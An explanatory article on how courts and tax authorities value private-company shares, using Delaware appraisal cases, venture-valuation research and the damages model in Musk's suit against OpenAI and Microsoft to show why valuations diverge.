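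Courts can disagree about how much control adds to the value of shares for tax purposes. The Journal of Accountancy's *Valuing a Decedent's Closely Held Stock* (2001) discusses a dispute over shares in the Idaho food company J.R. Simplot, which had about 76 voting shares and more than 141,000 nonvoting ones. An estate that held 18 of the voting shares valued them at $2,650 each. The IRS valued them at about $802,000 each, and the Tax Court chose about $215,500. In 2001 an appeals court sided with the estate because 18 votes out of 76 gave a buyer no control that could be turned into money.

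Delaware uses a different standard, fair value, when shareholders object to certain mergers. Section 262 of its corporation statute lets them ask the Court of Chancery to value their shares, and the judge must leave out any value that comes from the merger itself. In *Cavalier Oil v. Harnett* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply a minority discount to a stake of about 1.5%, because the discount would have penalized the shareholder for lacking control and enriched the majority.

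The same stake can have different correct values in an appraisal case and a tax valuation. Suppose someone owns 10% of a company worth $1 billion. In an appraisal case, the stake is worth $100 million. A tax appraiser might take off 20% for lack of control and then 25% because the shares are hard to sell, which leaves $60 million.

Charities usually have to get fair market value for what they give up, so similar discounts could matter to OpenAI's recapitalization. The Foundation can't easily sell a quarter of a private company, and a 15% discount would reduce the value of its shares from $130 billion to about $110 billion. But the claim on excess profits that it gave up was even harder to sell, so discounting for this reason would lower the value of both sides of the exchange.

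In *Oberly v. Kirby*, where insiders stood to gain from the deal, the court applied the entire fairness test. Under that test, the judge can accept any price within a fair range, so a defendant can win without the court settling on a value.

Disgorgement takes away what a wrongdoer gained, even if the victim lost much less. It is hard to work out how much of the gain came from the wrong and how much came from the wrongdoer's own work, other people's money or luck.

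Courts can also differ because they value a company as of different dates. In an appraisal case, the judge values the shares as of the merger, but a claim for wrongful profits can include years of later gains in an asset's value. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and by May 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, according to AP. Two courts that agreed on everything except which of those dates to use could differ more than fivefold.

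### Small changes in a cash-flow model

Experts often value private companies with a discounted cash flow model. They forecast the cash the business will produce each year, then reduce each year's amount because later money is worth less than money today and may never arrive. The discount rate determines how steeply they reduce it. If cash flow grows at a steady rate forever, the calculation comes down to one line:

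value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If a company will produce $10 million next year, it is worth $111 million at a 12% discount rate and 3% growth (10 ÷ 0.09), but $250 million at a 9% discount rate and 5% growth (10 ÷ 0.04).

| Value in millions | 3% growth | 4% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% discount rate | $111 | $125 | $143 |
| 10.5% discount rate | $133 | $154 | $182 |
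| 9% discount rate | $167 | $200 | $250 |

The formula divides by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, so the value becomes more sensitive to both as they get closer. At a 12% discount rate, raising growth from 3% to 4% adds about an eighth to the value. At 9%, raising growth from 4% to 5% adds a quarter. A judge can rule out some combinations of rates, since a company that grew faster than the economy forever would eventually be larger than the economy, but the remaining combinations still produce a wide range of values.

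In practice, experts forecast the first five or ten years separately and use the formula only for later years. An AI developer is especially hard to value this way. If it will spend more than it earns for several years, those losses reduce its total value, so the distant future accounts for more than 100% of that total, and nobody has good evidence about that period.

### SourceHOV

*SourceHOV*, a Delaware appraisal case, shows how these choices affect valuations in court. SourceHOV processed documents and payments for other businesses. In 2017 it combined with two other companies, and investors holding about 6.5% of its shares asked the court to value their shares. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights, who heard the case, described the experts' conclusions as "solar systems apart" (*Manichaean Capital, LLC v. SourceHOV Holdings, Inc*, 2020).

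| | Value per share |
|---|---|
| The investors' expert | $5,079 |
| The company's expert, in his first report | $1,723 |
| The company's expert, after corrections | $2,817 |
| The company itself | $1,633 |
| The court | $4,591 |

Both experts used cash-flow models that required SourceHOV's beta, which measures how strongly a share's price moves with the stock market. SourceHOV had no listed shares, so they had to estimate it. The investors' expert looked at 19 similar listed companies and, to be cautious, used the riskiest. The company's expert thought none of them were similar enough and worked backward from the roughly 11% interest that SourceHOV paid on its debts. Leaving aside the effect of debt, the investors' expert arrived at a discount rate of 12.4% and the company's expert at 13.69%. They also used different forecasts.

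Slights found the second method novel and unsupported by the evidence. He criticized the company more harshly, calling its proposed value "incredible". That value was well below its own expert's estimate.

According to Stout's *Delaware Chancery Court Sides With Petitioner's Expert in Appraisal Proceeding*, he changed only one of the inputs used by the investors' expert. He changed the size premium, which is added to the discount rate because investors see small companies as riskier. The two experts differed on it by only 0.6 percentage points, yet the change took almost 10% off the share price. Debt magnified the effect. The investors' expert valued the whole business at about $1.8 billion, but the shares were worth only about $800 million after debts and other adjustments, so a 5% fall in the value of the business would take about 11% off the value of the shares.

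The *Brief of Corporate Finance Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2020) supported the company's appeal, but the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in January 2021 for the reasons Slights had given.

### Why the latest funding round is not the company's value

A recent sale of shares can be better evidence of a company's value than a forecast, depending on who bought the shares and on what terms. About a year before its merger, SourceHOV offered existing shareholders new shares at $1,600 each, which valued its equity at $231 million. Its own financial adviser later put the value at $527 million to $993 million. The investors' expert disregarded the $1,600 price because the people on both sides of the sale had conflicts of interest.

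For technology start-ups, the usual error is instead to overstate the value. A start-up's reported valuation is normally the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. But the newest investors often receive preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. Suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares and sells 10 million preferred shares at $10 each. Its reported valuation is $1 billion. If an ordinary share is worth only $7 because it lacks those protections, the company is worth $730 million.

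*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) measured this effect for 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It modelled the value of each class of shares separately, using the terms in legal filings. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the modelled values, and for 14 companies they were more than double.

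The protections explain most of the gap. Of the 135 companies Gornall and Strebulaev studied, 15% guaranteed recent investors a return if the company went public, 24% let them veto a public offering at a low price, and 30% had to pay them before all other investors. The study found that the reported valuations overstated the value of ordinary shares by 56%, and that 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

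The study's estimates depend on a model's assumptions, and the companies in its sample predate today's AI developers, so the estimates don't justify simply taking a third off OpenAI's valuation. By the same reasoning, though, if later investors in OpenAI have protections that the Foundation's shares lack, the Foundation's stake is worth less than 26% of the reported valuation. The IRS takes the same approach in *Rev. Rul. 83-120* (1983), which sets out extra factors for valuing common and preferred stock in recapitalizations of closely held businesses.

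This problem can also affect employees. In *Howard v. Tanium, Inc.* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), an expert for a worker at Tanium, a private software company, argued that the company had misstated the value of his stock compensation because its preferred shares were worth more than its common shares. The judge excluded part of her report.

### The check that listed companies have

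Thousands of investors help set a listed company's share price every day, and anyone who thinks the price is too low can buy. Three Delaware Supreme Court decisions have made judges rely much more on market prices as evidence of a company's value.

In *DFC* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had valued a payday lender above the price its buyer had paid. Later that year it reversed a similar ruling on the computer maker Dell, whose founder and a private-equity firm had bought out the other shareholders for $13.75 a share. In *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* (2016), Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery had used a cash-flow model to value the shares at $17.62. The Supreme Court held that he should have given heavy weight to the market evidence, because Dell's shares traded widely and any other bidder could have offered more.

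Laster then relied on market prices more than the Supreme Court wanted. Hewlett-Packard had bought Aruba Networks, which made wireless equipment, for $24.67 a share. In *Verition Partners Master Fund Ltd. v. Aruba Networks, Inc.*, he read *Dell* and *DFC* as endorsing the market price of a widely traded company, and set Aruba's fair value at $17.13 a share. In 2019 the Supreme Court raised it to $19.10, the deal price minus the savings Hewlett-Packard expected from the merger. So even a listed company can have three defensible values, but here the highest was only 44% above the lowest, and the judges could explain exactly why they differed.

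Slights had no such evidence for SourceHOV, because the company was private and its managers had made no real effort to find the best buyer. OpenAI falls in between. Many sophisticated investors have bought its shares, and an IPO would give those shares a daily price. But nobody ever traded the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the investors' caps, so even that price would be only indirect evidence of what the nonprofit gave up.

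### When the experts can't both be right

Slights listed several other cases with a similar gap between the experts' valuations. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), which concerned a telephone company in the US Virgin Islands, the shareholders' expert valued the shares at $41 each and the other side's expert at $10.38. The court valued them at $38.05, more than three times what the shareholders had received.

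The shareholders don't always win. In a 2020 case about the private technology company Synapse Wireless, the experts again gave very different values. The judge adopted the company's valuation rather than splitting the difference for the sake of fairness, according to The National Law Review's *Delaware Chancery Court Parses Valuation Methods in Battle of the Experts*.

The largest gap between valuations arose in the litigation over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar-panel company, for about $2.1 billion in Tesla shares. Musk was SolarCity's chairman and the largest shareholder in both companies. Tesla shareholders sued for as much as $13 billion. Their expert testified that SolarCity had been insolvent and its shares worthless. Musk's side relied on SolarCity's market price and the analysis of Tesla's bankers.

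Slights, who also heard this case, ruled for Musk in 2022. He found that Musk had been "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be", but that the price was fair. The test was entire fairness, so Slights didn't have to calculate what SolarCity was worth. It was hard to argue that the company was worth nothing, because investors had been buying its listed shares every day. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2023.

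These cases probably make experts look further apart than they usually are. If two experts nearly agree, their clients have little reason to pay for a trial, so judges mostly see the largest disagreements. An expert whose client wants a high price also has an incentive to resolve each doubt upward, while the opposing expert has an incentive to resolve it downward. A dozen small choices in the same direction can produce a very large gap, even if each is defensible.

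### Musk's $134 billion claim

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft asked for disgorgement, so his expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, estimated what the defendants had gained from Musk's contributions rather than what Musk had lost. He put OpenAI's gain at $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion and Microsoft's at $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026).

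For OpenAI, Wazzan's model had three steps:

1. He took the value of the for-profit company. This was $500 billion, as Drew reported in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*.
2. He multiplied it by the nonprofit's share of the company.
3. He multiplied the result by the part of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk, which he put at 50% to 75%.

The low end, $65.5 billion, is half of $131 billion, the value of a 26.2% share of a $500 billion company. The high end, $109.4 billion, is 75% of about $146 billion, or 29% of the company, so Wazzan presumably counted something besides the ordinary shares, perhaps the warrant.

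Most of the argument was about the third step. Wazzan based his 50% to 75% on Musk's share of the donations before he left in 2018, the ownership stakes the founders had discussed in 2017 for a possible company, Musk's stake in his AI company xAI, and his nonfinancial help, such as recruiting.

#### The objections

The defendants disputed nearly every part of this in OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), which Microsoft also signed. They said Wazzan had never explained how much weight he gave each factor, so nobody could repeat his calculation. When their lawyers asked how much of the range came from Musk's donations and how much from his other help, Wazzan answered, "I haven't parsed it out."

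He also hadn't estimated what anyone else contributed, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever, though he had called the comparison necessary. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but admitted that he didn't know who Kingma was.

The defendants also pointed out that the 2017 ownership figures assumed Musk would invest $100 million in a new company, which he never did. Wazzan used Musk's stake in xAI but left out his smaller stakes in companies such as Tesla. For Microsoft, Wazzan took 26.2% of Microsoft's share of OpenAI's value and then attributed part of that to Musk. The defendants called this double counting, because Wazzan's figure for OpenAI was already supposed to cover everything that flowed from Musk's gifts.

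Musk argued that an early investor in a start-up can make many times the original investment, according to Business Recorder's *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft in 'wrongful gains'* (2026). This comparison is the weakest part of his case, because a donor, unlike an investor who buys shares, gives up any right to profit. If a court had ordered OpenAI to return Musk's $38 million with 10% interest a year for nine years, he would have received about $90 million. The low end of Wazzan's estimate for OpenAI alone was more than 700 times that amount.

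But disgorgement is meant to stop wrongdoers from keeping their gains, and interest on the gift would not do that if OpenAI had misused the gift. The better criticism is that Wazzan assumed almost the whole increase in value was wrongful. Thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars from investors also contributed to OpenAI's value, and most of them arrived after Musk had left.

#### Why the judge let it in

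At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said of the model, "Do I find it convincing? Not really," according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. She also observed that without Wazzan, Musk would have no evidence of damages.

The judge still allowed the expert to testify. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she explained that the question was whether his method was unreliable, not whether she agreed with him. She found that he had given reasons for each factor and that the facts were unusual enough to justify a new approach. If he had picked convenient factors, the defendants could show that at trial. She left the double-counting issue until after trial, but ruled that Musk could not recover the same money twice.

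#### A change of plan before trial

On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk said he would no longer seek the money for himself. He now wanted it returned to the charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'*.

This helped Musk in public, but it made the damages model much less useful. Wazzan had testified that "all of it", meaning OpenAI's entire wrongful gain, belonged to the nonprofit, and a court can't enrich a charity by ordering it to pay itself. OpenAI objected that Musk had not identified whose gains he now wanted returned, and that Wazzan had never calculated any for Altman, Brockman or OpenAI's other companies. Only Wazzan's estimate for Microsoft fitted the new plan.

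The judge planned to set any remedies herself, without the jury, in a second phase of the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She dismissed the claims as filed too late, so she never ruled on the amount. Only one side's expert proposed the range of $79 billion to $134 billion, and a later plaintiff can't cite it as a court's finding.

### Why settlements leave no precedent

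Most disputes over value end in settlements, which give later courts little guidance. Judges follow earlier rulings on the law, but parties who settle don't ask for a ruling and often keep their valuations confidential.

The amount of a settlement is also a poor guide to value, because it reflects the risk of losing. If a charity has a 30% chance of winning $10 billion, it might reasonably settle for $3 billion. Someone who saw only the payment couldn't tell whether the charity had lost $3 billion and was certain to win, or had lost far more and had a doubtful case. Federal evidence rules generally keep settlements from being used to prove what a disputed claim was worth. In the SolarCity case, Tesla's other directors settled for $60 million before the trial, but that amount doesn't show what SolarCity was worth.

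OpenAI's agreements with the states had no more effect in *Musk v. Altman*. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the California memorandum and Delaware's Statement of No Objection from evidence. She noted that the memorandum, by its own terms, has "no impact on any other case", and that nobody from either attorney general's office would be in court to answer questions. OpenAI's witnesses could mention that negotiations had taken place, but not how they ended. So although two states reviewed the largest conversion of an AI nonprofit, one of them with an investment bank's help, their reviews gave the next judge no valuation to use as a starting point.

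The states could change this and still settle cases. If an attorney general published the valuation report with the agreement, even with trade secrets removed, other regulators could at least reuse its method.

### Could a better process settle the price?

#### Auctions

An open auction replaces experts' opinions of a company's value with offers from buyers who have to pay. Rival bids for the insurer Health Net did more than any appraisal to show that the price was low. But an auction needs several serious bidders and a seller who is free to accept the best offer. A charity that controls an AI developer to protect its mission may not be free to sell that control.

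Before a recapitalization, the charity could still auction a small block of ordinary shares to outside investors. This would test the value of the shares it was about to receive. To test the value of the old claim it was giving up, the charity would also have to auction a small piece of that claim.

#### Payment in shares

If a charity takes shares instead of cash, nobody has to decide what the whole company is worth. A charity with a 26% stake owns 26% of the company whether it turns out to be worth $100 billion or $1 trillion. Taking shares is probably the charity's best protection when the company's managers know more about its prospects than the charity does.

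When a charity is paid in shares, the parties still have to agree on what percentage of the company it gets. That is simple if the charity already owns ordinary shares, but for OpenAI's nonprofit the percentage depended on how likely enormous profits were, so the dispute over value became a dispute over the percentage. Payment in shares also leaves the charity with most of its wealth in one company.

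#### Later adjustments to the price

Parties who disagree about a company's value can also make part of the price depend on a later event. Suppose a buyer thinks a charity's stake is worth $100 million, and the charity thinks it is worth $250 million. The buyer could pay $100 million now and another $150 million if the company goes public within ten years at a price that makes the stake worth $250 million or more.

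OpenAI's warrant is a version of this idea that takes effect if the share price rises tenfold. A sliding scale would work better than a single trigger, because a buyer who has to pay $150 million when a valuation reaches $250 million has a strong reason to keep it at $249 million. The agreement would also have to specify who measures the value and what happens if the company issues new shares or merges.

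#### Neutral experts

Federal and Delaware rules let a judge appoint an independent expert. This removes the incentive to please a client, but the valuation still depends heavily on the expert's assumptions. Choosing a discount rate of 9% instead of 12%, for example, would greatly change the result, and a judge might find it harder to question an expert the court had chosen.

Courts could improve valuations more cheaply by making the opposing experts use one shared model and list every input on which they differ. *SourceHOV* suggests this could help. The company's expert raised his valuation of the equity by 63% after accepting the investors' expert's points about depreciation and past tax losses. These were corrections rather than differences of judgment, and the experts would have found them with a shared model before anyone went to court.

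Some arbitrators must pick one side's figure without changing it, which gives each side a reason to propose a moderate one. A Delaware judge can't commit in advance to doing this in an appraisal case. In *Gonsalves v. Straight Arrow Publishers*, the trial judge said before hearing the evidence that he was inclined to accept one expert "hook, line and sinker". The Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision in 1997 because the statute requires the court itself to appraise the shares. A judge may adopt one expert's whole valuation, but only after weighing the evidence.

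### Where courts are fairly consistent

Judges' choices of valuation method follow a pattern, though a list of the experts' figures can make the process look random. According to *Appraisal* (2021), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, Delaware judges usually rely on the deal price or other market evidence when the company was sold properly, and turn to cash-flow models when there are serious doubts about the sale. The courts used different methods in *Dell* and *SourceHOV* because Dell had a real market for its shares and SourceHOV didn't.

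The legal standards are also more predictable than the valuations. A lawyer can say in advance that a Delaware appraisal will not include a minority discount and that a tax valuation of the same shares probably will. If the two courts' valuations differ by 40%, most of the gap may come from this known difference in rules.

Judges also tend to trust forecasts that managers made for ordinary business purposes over forecasts made for a lawsuit. In *SourceHOV*, the investors' expert used projections that the company had prepared for its lenders, and his assumptions about the company's debt matched what it had told its auditors. The company had trouble explaining why the court should accept a more pessimistic view. An AI developer that gave one forecast to investors and another to a court would face the same difficulty.

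The critics have a stronger argument when a case has no close precedent. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed Wazzan's model partly because the facts were so new, and another judge could reasonably have excluded it. A charity's claim to profits above a cap would be nearly as unfamiliar. Experts could value it with the methods they use for stock options, but they would have to estimate how widely the company's future value might vary, and no court has yet had to choose such an estimate for an AI developer.
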